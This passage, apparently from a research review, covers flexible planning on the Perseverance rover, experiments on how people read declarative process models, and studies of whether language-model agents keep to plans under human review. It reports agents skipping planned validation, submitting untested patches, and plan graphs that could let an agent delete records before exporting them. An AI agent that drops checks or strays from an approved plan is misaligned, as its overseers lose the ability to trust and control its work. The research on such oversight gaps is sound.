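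Flexible plans also helped when activities failed. On sols 942 and 947, attempts to collect a rock sample failed. The scheduler cancelled the heating and waking time for the steps that could no longer run, which saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge each time. In the next three-sol plan, the rover collected the sample on its third attempt and drove more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that fixed sequences would have required three more planning cycles to reach the same point.

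On sol 1250, part of the robotic arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than predicted. A master sequence would have tried to move the arm anyway and triggered a fault. Heating delays had caused such faults eight times on earlier sols. The scheduler waited, and the time windows were wide enough for the arm activity and a later drive to still go ahead.

About half of the saved energy went unused, however. The battery was often nearly full, so the rover had to discard the excess, which amounted to more than twice the energy it used for driving in the same period. This happened partly because the models on Earth were too conservative, so staff approved fewer activities than the rover could have managed. The flexible executor couldn't use the saved energy for activities outside the plan.

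Optional activities partly solve this problem because staff don't count them against the predicted energy budget. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran, adding about 7.7% to the number of activities. One activity to film dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

People who built or operated the system wrote all of these reports, and nobody ran a second rover on fixed sequences for comparison. The energy balance and the number of completed activities are fairly direct measurements. Claims about how many days the mission saved are less certain, because an early success or failure affects every later plan. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to project accurately how the mission would have gone otherwise.

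### When flexible plans caused surprises

Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission recorded 159 incidents. Waldram counts 25 of them as related to Simple Planner, a broad count that includes problems with the new tools on Earth. Gaines reports that flaws in the onboard software contributed to two losses in the first year. In one, an activity did not get scheduled, and in the other, the rover rejected a plan that staff had activated in an unusual way. The mission has returned to master sequences only when the Sun blocked communication, during software updates, and to recover from faults.

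Heating caused some of the hardest problems. If an activity had a narrow time window and its equipment warmed up slowly, it could miss the window, and the scheduler would drop it. Tightening the plan had therefore made it more likely to fail. The planning tool now identifies heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility and adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, which uses extra energy but allows for a delay.

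Sleeping between activities could also be dangerous for the rover, a problem similar to the toy-car factory's leaking air container. The rover normally sleeps to save energy, but switching the heater for its sample-handling arm on or off puts extra load on the arm, which could disturb its force measurements or damage it. Operators therefore force the rover to stay awake through several activities, which Waldram calls "unnatural" for the scheduler.

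Hazelrig and colleagues add that experienced staff found the new failures harder to recognize and fix than ordinary command errors. The mission still had three inconsistent power models, and hidden workarounds for heating sometimes made the rover appear to violate the laws of physics. Staff tolerated these problems because the system brought large benefits.

### What operators wanted before they gave up control

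Connell and colleagues found that agreeing on the new process and earning trust were often harder than developing the software. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) report in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* that scientists had worried the new system would harm their observations. The developers met instrument teams weekly for several months and stressed that scientists would still decide what each activity did and when it could run. Teams could also restrict the flexibility of any observation that depended on precise timing.

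The operators then gave up control gradually. In the first test on Mars, in 2023, the scheduler ran the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities. The second test added communication and sleep, and the third covered a full sol of real work. When regular use began that October, the planning tools automatically added constraints to every plan that kept activities in order and limited how far they could move. Operators later allowed the rover to reorder activities and add optional ones.

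Before the switch, staff also wrote down conditions for returning to master sequences, including planning shifts that remained too long, gaps in the simulator's checks and almost any strange behaviour in the heating system.

More than 150 staff took part in training that included over ten hours of material. A specialist in the scheduler also joined the planning team for about the first six months. Many of the staff already had years of experience with the rover. Their success doesn't show that someone with less training could review an unfamiliar plan equally well.

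When several observations run as a single onboard activity, the planning tool has to combine their time windows. At first, it allowed only times that suited every observation, because the developers feared that breaking a promise to one science team would damage trust. Hazelrig and colleagues report that this rule felt "draconian", and that all the teams accepted a looser one that should work 99% of the time.

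The early restrictions also became less popular as operators gained experience. Waldram recalls that once operators had seen the scheduler follow their constraints and save energy, lifting the restrictions became the project's highest strategic priority, apart from urgent fixes and procedure updates.

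## Experiments on people who read open specifications

The people who review Perseverance's plans had years of experience with the rover before those plans became flexible. Most experiments on other readers come from business process modelling, where companies document how to do jobs such as fixing a software bug or repairing a returned device. Researchers in that field disagree about whether such a document should state the steps to follow or only the limits to respect, and some have tested how well people understand each kind.

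### A document that states only limits

An imperative process model works like a flowchart. It shows where to start, what comes next, and where the work branches or loops. A declarative model lists constraints and permits everything they don't rule out. Much of the research on declarative models uses Declare, a language formerly called ConDec. Its constraints include these:

| Constraint | Meaning |
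|---|---|
| Exactly | A step happens a fixed number of times |
| Precedence | B can't happen until A has happened |
| Response | Whenever A happens, B must happen at some later point |
| Chained response | Whenever A happens, B must happen immediately afterwards |
| Negative coexistence | A and B can't both happen in the same run |

Haisjackl, Zugal and colleagues (2015), in *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models*, illustrate the format with six activities and three constraints. In the toy-car factory, the activities could be painting a car red, painting it blue, polishing it, photographing it, weighing it and boxing it, with these limits:

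- Nobody may paint the same car both red and blue.
- Whenever someone polishes a car, someone must box it later.
- Someone must box each car exactly once.

| Run | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Yes | The constraints require nothing else |
| Paint red, paint red again, photograph, box | Yes | No constraint limits repainting in the same colour |
| Paint blue, box, polish | No | Boxing must follow polishing |
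| Paint blue, box, polish, box | No | Boxing may happen only once |

The last two constraints together forbid polishing a car after boxing it, although neither does so alone. Researchers call this a hidden dependency. A reader can find it only by working out what the constraints imply together.

Declare leaves more open than a partial-order plan does. Every step of a partial-order plan happens exactly once, whereas a Declare model lets the executor skip or repeat any activity unless a constraint prevents it.

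### Comparing limits with steps

In *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages*, Fahland, Lübke and colleagues (2009) distinguish two kinds of question a reader might have about a process. Sequential questions are about what can come immediately before or after a step, such as what the factory can do next once the tyres are full. Circumstantial questions are about the conditions under which something happens, such as what combination of events would let the factory ship a car without polishing it. Earlier studies of programmers had found that imperative and declarative languages each made one of these kinds of information easier to find, so Fahland and colleagues predicted that people would understand flowcharts better for sequential questions and lists of constraints better for circumstantial ones.

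Pichler, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages*, tested both predictions on 27 students. They drew each of four processes both as a flowchart in the standard notation BPMN and in ConDec, and checked that the two versions permitted the same runs. Each student answered four sequential and four circumstantial questions about each of two flowcharts and two ConDec models. The activities had random letters for names, so knowledge of the business couldn't help.

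| Questions | Correct out of 4, flowchart | Correct out of 4, constraints | Minutes, flowchart | Minutes, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3.26 | 2.61 | 1.91 | 2.21 |
| Circumstantial | 2.87 | 2.44 | 2.06 | 2.79 |

The students did better with flowcharts on both kinds of question. Overall, they answered 77% of questions correctly with flowcharts and 63% with constraints, and took about a quarter longer with constraints. The gap in accuracy was smaller for circumstantial questions, which is consistent with the theory, but chance could easily have made the gaps differ that much in so small a group.

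The students knew flowcharts much better than constraint models, and Pichler and colleagues saw signs that the students were still learning the constraint format during the experiment. Some of the flowcharts' advantage may therefore come from familiarity. Pichler and colleagues called for a replication with people equally trained in both formats.

Both versions of each process left the executor the same freedom and differed only in notation, so even a perfect replication wouldn't show that open plans are harder to understand than rigid ones. The result suggests that a reviewer may understand a partly open plan better as a flowchart with branches than as a list of constraints.

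How well people understand a model doesn't show how well they can use it, either. In *Declarative Versus Imperative Business Process Languages*, Silva, de Oliveira and colleagues (2014) had students model the requirements of a real software company and then adapt their models to unexpected situations. Declarative models showed no statistically significant advantage over imperative ones, although this kind of adaptation is supposed to be their strength.

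### Mistakes by trained readers

In 2012, Haisjackl and colleagues asked nine doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to think aloud while describing four real processes written in ConDec, to find out what mistakes readers make. All nine knew process modelling well and had a summary of the constraints to refer to.

Participants tried to turn the constraints into a story. They looked for a starting point, described the activities in their probable order, and then moved on to the next connected group. Some struggled when a model had no obvious beginning ("I've got no clue where to start in this model"). Although describing one likely run is a natural way to explain a process, it works poorly for reviewing a plan.

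Four of the nine also misread the precedence constraint. In one model, a quality check could happen only after goods had arrived, and a reader took this to mean that a check had to follow every delivery. A reviewer who made this mistake would think a document required a safety check that the executor was free to skip. The mistake would be harmless in an ordinary partial-order plan, where both steps always happen and the two readings are equivalent. It could matter in a plan with optional activities, like Perseverance's, or in a hierarchical plan where only some methods include the check.

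The readers wrote 36 descriptions of four processes, three of which had hidden dependencies. They mentioned a hidden dependency in only 8 of the 27 descriptions of those three. The task was only to explain roughly what each process did, so a reader might have noticed a dependency and not thought it worth mentioning. Five of the eight mentions came from the process with the fewest activities and constraints.

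Each reader saw two of the processes with some activities grouped into sub-processes. Readers left out 27 of 294 activities when describing the ungrouped versions, but only 5 of 331 when describing the grouped ones. Grouping didn't help them notice limits on how often an activity could happen, as they left out 44% of these limits in both versions. Blocks and abstract tasks might similarly help a reviewer keep track of a long plan's steps without making its constraints any easier to notice.

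A second study, in 2013, tested understanding more directly. Sixteen researchers each worked with two models of 12 to 24 activities. They had to give examples of permitted and forbidden runs and answer true-or-false questions. Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues (2014) analysed their answers in *Understanding Declare models*.

| Task | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give a run that the model forbids | 64 | 2 (3%) |
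| Give the shortest permitted run | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Give another permitted run | 64 | 18 (28%) |
| Answer a question that depends on a hidden dependency | 64 | 14 (22%) |

Forbidden runs are easier to construct than permitted ones, because a forbidden run only has to break one constraint, while a permitted run has to satisfy them all. Reviewers need the harder skill, since finding a dangerous gap in a plan requires thinking of a harmful run that every constraint allows.

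The researchers made mistakes even when they knew the rules. They correctly answered all 32 simple questions about how often an activity could or had to happen, but 8 of their 18 wrong examples of permitted runs left out an activity that the model required. Their success on true-or-false questions about hidden dependencies is also less impressive than it looks, since guessing would get about half of them right. When Haisjackl and colleagues asked the participants to point out hidden dependencies themselves, 5 of the 16 named none, and only 4 named real ones without also naming a false one.

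Readers could also misjudge the effect of a simplification. One model required people to write a test before first running it, and to run it immediately after writing it. One reader suggested merging the two constraints into a single, stricter one, which would have prevented anyone from rerunning the test later, for example after changing the code. A reviewer who simplifies a plan this way could remove freedom that the executor needs.

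The number of declarative models that someone had read in the previous year correlated strongly with their accuracy (0.76), but no measure of experience with imperative models, such as flowcharts, correlated significantly. These figures are rough because there were only 16 participants, and some people may have read more declarative models because they were good at it. Still, the pattern supports the idea that unfamiliarity held back Pichler and colleagues' students.

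A partial-order plan should be easier to read than most of these models because it has one kind of constraint, and its only hidden orderings follow from chains of constraints, such as pressurizing before mounting. But a reader who knows every ordering constraint can still miss a problem like the blocked fire door.

### Helping readers combine constraints

If combinations of constraints cause readers the most trouble, a program could work out their combined effects. *Discovering hidden dependencies in constraint-based declarative process models for improving understandability* (2018) describes a technique that finds hidden dependencies and displays them alongside the model. In experiments, this reduced the mental effort novices needed to understand the model. For a partial-order plan, a program could produce such a display quickly by listing every ordering that the stated constraints imply.

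Changing from diagrams to words has had mixed results. Some of the confusion over Declare may come from its arrows, which look like flowchart arrows but mean something else. *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models* (2015) therefore tested a purely textual notation, but readers made more errors with it, took longer and found it more effortful. Yet *Do Declarative Process Models Help to Reduce Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment with 75 people in which adding declarative diagrams to written business rules made readers' reasoning worse. The two results are compatible because the text in the first experiment was a modelling notation, while the rules in the second were text that people could already read. Neither result supports having a novice review a plan from a Declare diagram.

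A hybrid could use a flowchart for the fixed parts of a process and constraints for the rest. Practitioners interviewed for *Declarative modeling* (2014) preferred this to a complete switch to constraints, but their preference is little evidence of how well they would understand the result. *Evaluating Perceived Usefulness and Ease of Use of CMMN and DCR* (2021) mentions an exploratory study of how understandable one hybrid format was, but such a study is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

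Software can also check constraints while people work. In *The Declarative Approach to Business Process Execution*, Weber, Reijers and colleagues had 41 students plan and carry out simulated holidays in Alaska and California. Each student took one trip with few constraints and one with many. One constraint required two days' rest between diving and a sightseeing flight. The weather affected how much each activity was worth, so students had reason to change their plans during the trip. After every change, the program told them about any constraint they had broken.

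Weber and colleagues concluded that the students could cope effectively with the larger number of constraints. The experiment varied how much the rules left open, but the students were executors who needed to find one good trip, whereas a reviewer has to judge all the trips that someone else might take. The warnings may also have contributed a lot to the students' success by sparing them the work that Haisjackl and colleagues' readers found hardest.

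A program could help a reviewer find a dangerous run that the plan permits by generating permitted sequences for the reviewer to judge. Warnings about broken constraints wouldn't help, because such a run breaks none. Which sequences the program shows would matter, because people tend to imagine one likely run and may stop looking once they have seen it. For the wheel-fitting plan, one sequence with an early chassis and one with a late chassis would reveal the problem with the fire door. But the program could choose that pair on purpose only if someone had told it that the chassis's arrival time mattered. Otherwise, showing sequences that differ as much as possible seems reasonable, though none of these experiments tested it.

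### Reviewing plans written by a language model

Designers of AI systems are now proposing written limits for language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) would give each application a "behavioral envelope", a written specification of what its agents may do, along with points where they must stop and ask a person. Software would enforce the envelope, but people would still have to decide whether it permits the right things.

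So far, agents more commonly write a numbered list of steps for a person to review. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 people recruited online. An assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo planned six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Some could edit the plans first, and some could approve or correct each action as it came up.

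The table covers the 127 participants who couldn't edit the plans. Each range gives the figures for two groups, one of which could correct the assistant's actions during execution.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 72–78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 42–44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94–97% | 89–95% |
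| Book flights | Sound | 84–87% | 91–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6–23% |

Participants trusted both the flawed and the sound plans 87% of the time on average, so their answers didn't indicate which plans were flawed. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, which should, if anything, have made participants more suspicious.

The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so trusting it wasn't always a mistake. The currency plan never worked, which makes it the clearest test of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one main step. The assistant turned each main step into a single action, so it carried out only one transaction. The plan would have looked complete to someone who knew the task but had forgotten this rule. Participants had learned the rule in a tutorial, but at least four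 in five still trusted the plan. A reviewer of the robot's loading-bay plan could make a similar mistake.

The trip to Japan shows how a sound plan can fail because of a choice it leaves open. One step was to select an itinerary from the available suggestions, so approving the plan gave participants little control over which one the assistant chose. It often picked one that didn't match the request. When participants could correct its actions, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, so most of them still didn't correct the wrong itinerary.

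Editing helped slightly with the currency plan. The task succeeded for 10 to 13% of the participants who could edit the plan and for none of those who couldn't. But editing made the sound plans worse on average. For example, the alarm task succeeded for 75 to 82% of those who could edit its plan, compared with 89 to 95% of those who couldn't. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

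GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well today's assistants would perform. The findings about people may stay relevant for longer, although it isn't clear how better models would change them. Plans from better models would contain fewer mistakes, but reviewers might find the remaining ones harder to spot. Participants earned a bonus of only five pence for a correct result, so people spending their own money might read more carefully.

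### Testing the effect of openness

None of these experiments both varies how open a plan is and measures how many flaws reviewers catch. Pichler and colleagues changed the notation but not how much freedom it left. Weber and colleagues did vary that freedom, but they studied people carrying out plans rather than reviewing them. The study by He and colleagues measured whether people distrusted flawed plans, but it gave everyone numbered steps. Perseverance's planners gave only informal feedback on the Crosscheck tool.

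An experiment could show some reviewers a version of the wheel-fitting plan with a fixed sequence that moves the chassis first, and show others the partial-order plan with all eight sequences. In a briefing, half of each group would learn that a chassis waiting at station 2 blocks a fire door, which is acceptable only once the tyres are full. The other half would learn that the fire door is at station 1, where neither plan sends the chassis. Each plan would then be dangerous under one briefing and safe under the other, so the researchers could compare how often reviewers reject it in each case. They would need both cases because reviewers who reject everything would score well if only rejections of dangerous plans counted.

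The researchers would also need to vary how many of the permitted sequences are dangerous. Six of the eight block the door while the tyres are flat, so a reviewer who imagines one likely run has a good chance of noticing. A danger that arises only when the chassis moves first would affect two of the eight and would probably be easier to miss. A reviewer who misses it approves a plan that may still run safely, whereas a fixed sequence with the same flaw would cause harm every time. The researchers should therefore run the approved plans with several kinds of executor, including one that chooses the worst permitted order, and count how often they cause harm.

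More groups could see the open plan in different forms, such as a flowchart, a list of constraints with the implied ones added, or a few contrasting sequences. Everyone would need equal practice with their format, which Pichler and colleagues' students lacked. If reviewers caught 75% of the flaws in one version and 60% in another, about 150 people per version, each judging one dangerous plan, would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two versions would be feasible, since He and colleagues recruited more people than that in total.

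## Experiments on whether language-model agents keep to their plans

Perseverance's scheduler can't start a drive before the observations that must come first, because ordinary software enforces that constraint. A language-model agent usually receives its plan as text, and nothing forces it to follow the plan. Someone who approves the plan therefore needs to know whether every execution it permits is acceptable and whether the agent will stay within it.

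Two studies from 2026 measured how closely agents follow plans. Both compared runs against a fixed sequence, so some of the deviations they counted would be allowed under a partial-order plan.

### A four-phase plan for fixing bugs

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. The agent had to fix real bugs reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, using GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases:

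1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run that test again, and write others to check the fix.

The researchers also tried seven variations: removing the whole plan, removing reproduction, removing validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests, adding a final summary, moving the patch before reproduction, and repeating the standard plan every five steps.

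A program labelled each action with a phase, and its labels almost always matched those of two people who checked 320 actions. Liu and colleagues then calculated three scores:

- The phase score is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the run.
- The order score measures how many phases first appear in the right relative order.
- The extra-phase score falls when the agent does things outside the plan. With four planned phases and one unplanned kind of activity, it is 4/5.

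The formula for the order score is

order score = LIS(*i*₁, …, *i*ₘ) / *m*

where *m* is the number of phases in the plan and *i*ₖ is the position in the run at which the plan's *k*-th phase first appears. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the largest number of these positions that rise from left to right after dropping any that don't fit. Only first appearances count, so an agent can go back and patch the code again without losing points.

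### Rescoring a run that broke the order

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent worked on a reproduction test in steps 1 to 4, before it had looked at the code. It navigated the code in steps 5 to 7, first patched it at step 8 and first validated the patch at step 10. The plan lists navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in that order, and these first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three of the four numbers, such as 1, 8 and 10, so the order score is 3/4.

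Now suppose the plan requires both navigation and reproduction before the patch but leaves those two phases unordered. The plan then has two linearizations, and a fair score would compare the run with the closer one. With reproduction first, the positions are 1, 5, 8 and 10, which are in increasing order, so the score becomes 1.

The plan should leave reproduction and navigation unordered only if reproduction doesn't need anything that navigation supplies. A detailed bug report may contain all the code needed for a test, but otherwise the agent has to find out how the faulty function works. In this run, the agent kept rewriting its test, its first edit failed, and it didn't fix the bug. Liu and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps contributed to the failure. One run can't establish that, but if they are right, the plan should keep the ordering constraint.

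Other evaluations would score the same run differently. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts a task as complete if the agent made all the critical tool calls, in any order, so the run would get full marks if every phase were critical. *SIGIL* (2026) fails every requirement attached to a broken ordering constraint. If the constraint on the order of navigation and reproduction were attached to both phases, the run would get only two out of four.

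*DynSTEER* (2026) comes closest to using a partial-order plan. It has a language model draft several plans for a task and keeps the milestones that appear in most of the valid plans, with precedence constraints between them. This avoids penalizing an agent for not following one particular sequence, but it could drop an important safety check that only a minority of the drafts include.

### How much a looser order could excuse

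Loosening the plan's required order can't raise Liu and colleagues' order score above the phase score, because a phase the agent never carries out can't be in the right place under any order. A looser order could therefore raise the order score by at most the gap between the two. The table gives average scores for runs that fixed the bug, under two versions of the plan.

| Model | Standard plan with reminders: phases | Order | Plan with existing tests: phases | Order |
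|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

With four phases and regular reminders, the gap is at most 0.03. These agents lost points almost entirely by leaving phases out, and relaxing the required order wouldn't restore those points.

The other plan has six phases because it tells the agent to run the project's existing tests before navigation and again at the end. Devstral-small ran nearly all the phases but did the first set of tests after navigation, which accounts for most of its gap of 0.18. Reading code and running tests don't change the code, so the plan seems to have specified more order than it needed. But the order may affect the agent. Liu and colleagues think the long output of early tests distracted DeepSeek-V3 from finding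 the bug, a side effect that an ordinary list of preconditions and effects would leave out.

Liu and colleagues tested the importance of order more directly with a reordered plan, which instructed agents to patch the code before writing a reproduction test. Devstral-small mostly kept its usual order. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, and fixed 196 bugs, compared with 191 under the standard plan. The difference was negligible after accounting for random variation between runs, with success rates of 38.3% for the standard plan and 38% for the reordered one. Success fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, so the order seems to matter for some models but not others.

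The compliance scores for the reordered plan are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe labelling rules that count a new test as reproduction only if the agent writes it before its first patch. An agent that followed the reordered plan would therefore appear to have skipped reproduction, unless the labelling program used a different rule for that plan.

Agents that skip a planned step are not always making a mistake. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier bugs, where the report probably made the cause clear, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. A reviewer who accepts this could make reproduction optional in the plan, as Perseverance's operators do with some activities.

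Skipping validation is harder to defend. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without testing it, and the patch didn't work. GPT-5 mini's success rate dropped sharply when the researchers removed validation from the plan, because the model used validation to find and correct its own bad patches. No later step needs the validation result, but the reviewer does, much as a factory's reviewer might need a pressure reading that the rest of the plan never uses. A plan that left the order of steps open would still require validation.

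Repeating the plan every five steps improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance, left the other models' compliance about the same, and raised the success rate of all four. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages fill up the model's context. Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, although each model fixed some bugs it had failed to fix with the plan. In many of these cases, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent had then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test.

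### Checking plans that agents write themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents followed plans they had written themselves for each task, whereas Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same plan. The experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified). Each agent could see its plan as it chose one action at a time, but no software forced it to follow the plan.

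One household plan is to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The checker matches each step to an action and allows other actions in between, such as visiting a second countertop. But the run fails if any step the checker can score is missing or out of order.

The table shows how often the agents kept to their plans. Each range covers the three models.

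| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma kept to 12.1% of its bug-fixing plans, so the range should start at 12%. The text also gives 66 to 69% for WebArena, but the table gives 42 to 68%.

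The individual verdicts are also uncertain, because even a careful reader often can't tell whether a run followed a plan written in ordinary language. Two people who judged 100 household runs agreed on only 71% of them. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Agents may keep to longer plans less often partly because those plans have more pairs of steps to get in order. A sequence of 3 steps fixes the order of 3 pairs, a sequence of 5 fixes 10, and a sequence of 10 fixes 45. The checker fails the whole run if any pair is out of order. An agent with an 80% chance of doing each step in its place, however long the plan, would keep to 51% of three-step plans, 33% of five-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. The Mind2Web rates fall in much the same way,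 so they don't show that the agents became less reliable at each step in longer plans.

This can't explain the whole drop in ALFWorld. If agents had done each step as reliably as they did in plans of four or five steps, they would have kept to roughly 13 to 25% of nine-step plans, but they kept to almost none of the plans with eight to ten steps. Longer plans may go with harder tasks, and the agents may also have run out of actions, since each run was limited to 24.

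A single pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show whether an agent swapped two steps or left one out. A partial-order plan could permit the swap but not the omission. In the household example, the agent can't clean the mug before picking it up, so a plan with a looser order wouldn't help much. But an agent collecting a price from each of two websites could visit either site first.

The checker is also poorly suited to plans that list alternative routes. One agent that had to heat a tomato and throw it away listed one route for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. These are like two methods for the same task, so an agent should only need to complete one of them. Oota and colleagues warn that results for such plans aren't comparable with those for ordered sequences, but agents wrote few such plans.

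### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues then built software that controls how the agent carries out its plan. They tested four versions:

- The fixed version runs a complete sequence without changing it.
- The revisable version runs one step at a time and can rewrite the rest of the plan after each step.
- The hierarchical version divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to workers.
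- The search version tries up to four plans, restarting the environment each time, and has a model judge which run went best.

The table gives average success rates for the ordinary agent, which has the plan only as text, and for each version of the software.

| Benchmark and model | Plan as text | Fixed | Revisable | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 48% | 56% | 63% | 84% | 92% |
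| ALFWorld, Qwen | 54% | 55% | 66% | 71% | 80% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 15% | 52% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 36% | 37% | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 22% | 30% | 24% | 33% | 30% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma | 13% | 25% | 17% | 29% | 21% |

Oota and colleagues emphasize the gains from enforcing a plan's structure, such as the rise from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek on household tasks. Search has an unfair advantage because it gets several tries, but extra tries alone seem to explain little of its lead. When the researchers ran an agent without a written plan three times and used the same judge to pick a run, DeepSeek reached only 53%, compared with 44% for a single run.

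The results give less support to enforcing a fixed sequence. Enforcing one helped Gemma a great deal but made little difference to DeepSeek on SWE-bench or to Qwen on ALFWorld. On WebArena, it reduced DeepSeek's success rate from 47% to 37%. The hierarchical version did better than the fixed one in every row of the table. The versions differ in other ways besides flexibility, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it does suggest that software can control an agent without fixing every step in advance.

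Enforcement doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its plan either. Oota and colleagues treat the software-controlled runs as faithful by design, because the software decides which step comes next. But on SWE-bench, DeepSeek and Qwen completed every step of a fixed plan in only 1% of tasks. A reviewer who approved a plan that ends with validation could therefore still receive an unvalidated patch.

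A plan's apparent quality was also a poor predictor of success. A language model rated the household plans for completeness, feasibility and efficiency, but its ratings correlated with success on individual tasks at 0.18 at most.

### Results from newer models

The models in both studies are weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so current agents may follow plans more closely. Comparisons of newer models suggest that how closely an agent follows a plan depends on the model and on what counts as following the plan. In *AgentLens* (2026), reviewers found that GPT-5.5 was often better at following explicit procedures, such as waiting for a user's confirmation, while Opus 4.7 was better at meeting the task's requirements and checking its work properly.

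A newer model can be worse than an older one at carrying out a written procedure. *One Step at a Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of business procedures on which Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%.

Models also differ in how often they validate their work. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), the agents wrote programs that came with a demonstration script. Sonnet 4.6 ran the script at least once in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%.

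Running a test may not accomplish much, however. *FeatureArc* (2026) has coding agents build software in stages and checks each stage with hidden tests. Within groups of comparable runs, agents passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when their own final tests had passed and 47.9% when their own tests had failed. After a failed stage, they didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the following stages. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer models tested, used about 15% of its tool calls for testing, whether the previous stage had passed or failed. These agents could get full marks for including validation even when they learned little from it about whether the software worked.

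### Plans as dependency graphs

Some agents use plans that are closer to partial orders than to numbered lists. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives the example of finding out whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent looks up Google, looks up Instagram, finds Instagram's parent company, and compares the two companies. The agent can look up Google at any point before the comparison, so the four steps have three linearizations.

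The paper describes such plans by their depth, which is the number of steps in the longest chain, and their breadth, which is the total number of steps divided by the depth. The plan for the employee question has a depth of 3 and a breadth of 4/3. Greater breadth means more steps can run in parallel on average.

In *GAP* (2025), an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs the first one's output. Subtasks without an arrow between them count as independent, and the agent may run them at the same time. This works for looking up facts but can be dangerous when actions change things. Suppose an agent has to export a customer's records and delete the customer's account. Neither step needs the other's output, so a graph that shows only which outputs are needed would let the agent delete the account first. The causal-link test would detect the threat if the model listed the records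 as a precondition of the export and their loss as an effect of the deletion.

*GraSP* (2026) uses separate kinds of arrow for state, data and order, and treats an ordinary sequence as a graph with only order arrows. Separate arrows could help a reviewer see why a constraint exists. They would also help after a failure, because only the steps that depend on the failed one become invalid.

*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) distinguishes graphs that only help a model reason from those that control what an agent does. Plan Like a Graph, for example, uses ordering constraints to work out the shortest time a job could take, but its tests don't include running the job. LLMCompiler, by contrast, starts each tool call once the calls it depends on have finished.

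Even a graph that governs execution can change after approval. After a failure, *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) replaces the smallest affected part of the graph and keeps the results the agent has already verified. This saves work, but the new part may contain steps the reviewer never saw.

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) found that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used a plain loop in which the model repeatedly decides what to do next. A model that revises its plan in such a loop can overwrite the old one, so nobody can tell which plan governed which actions. The paper proposes software that keeps each version of a plan fixed while the agent carries it out. A reviewer could then insist on approving each new version, or at least any that adds new kinds of action.

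### Learning which orders matter

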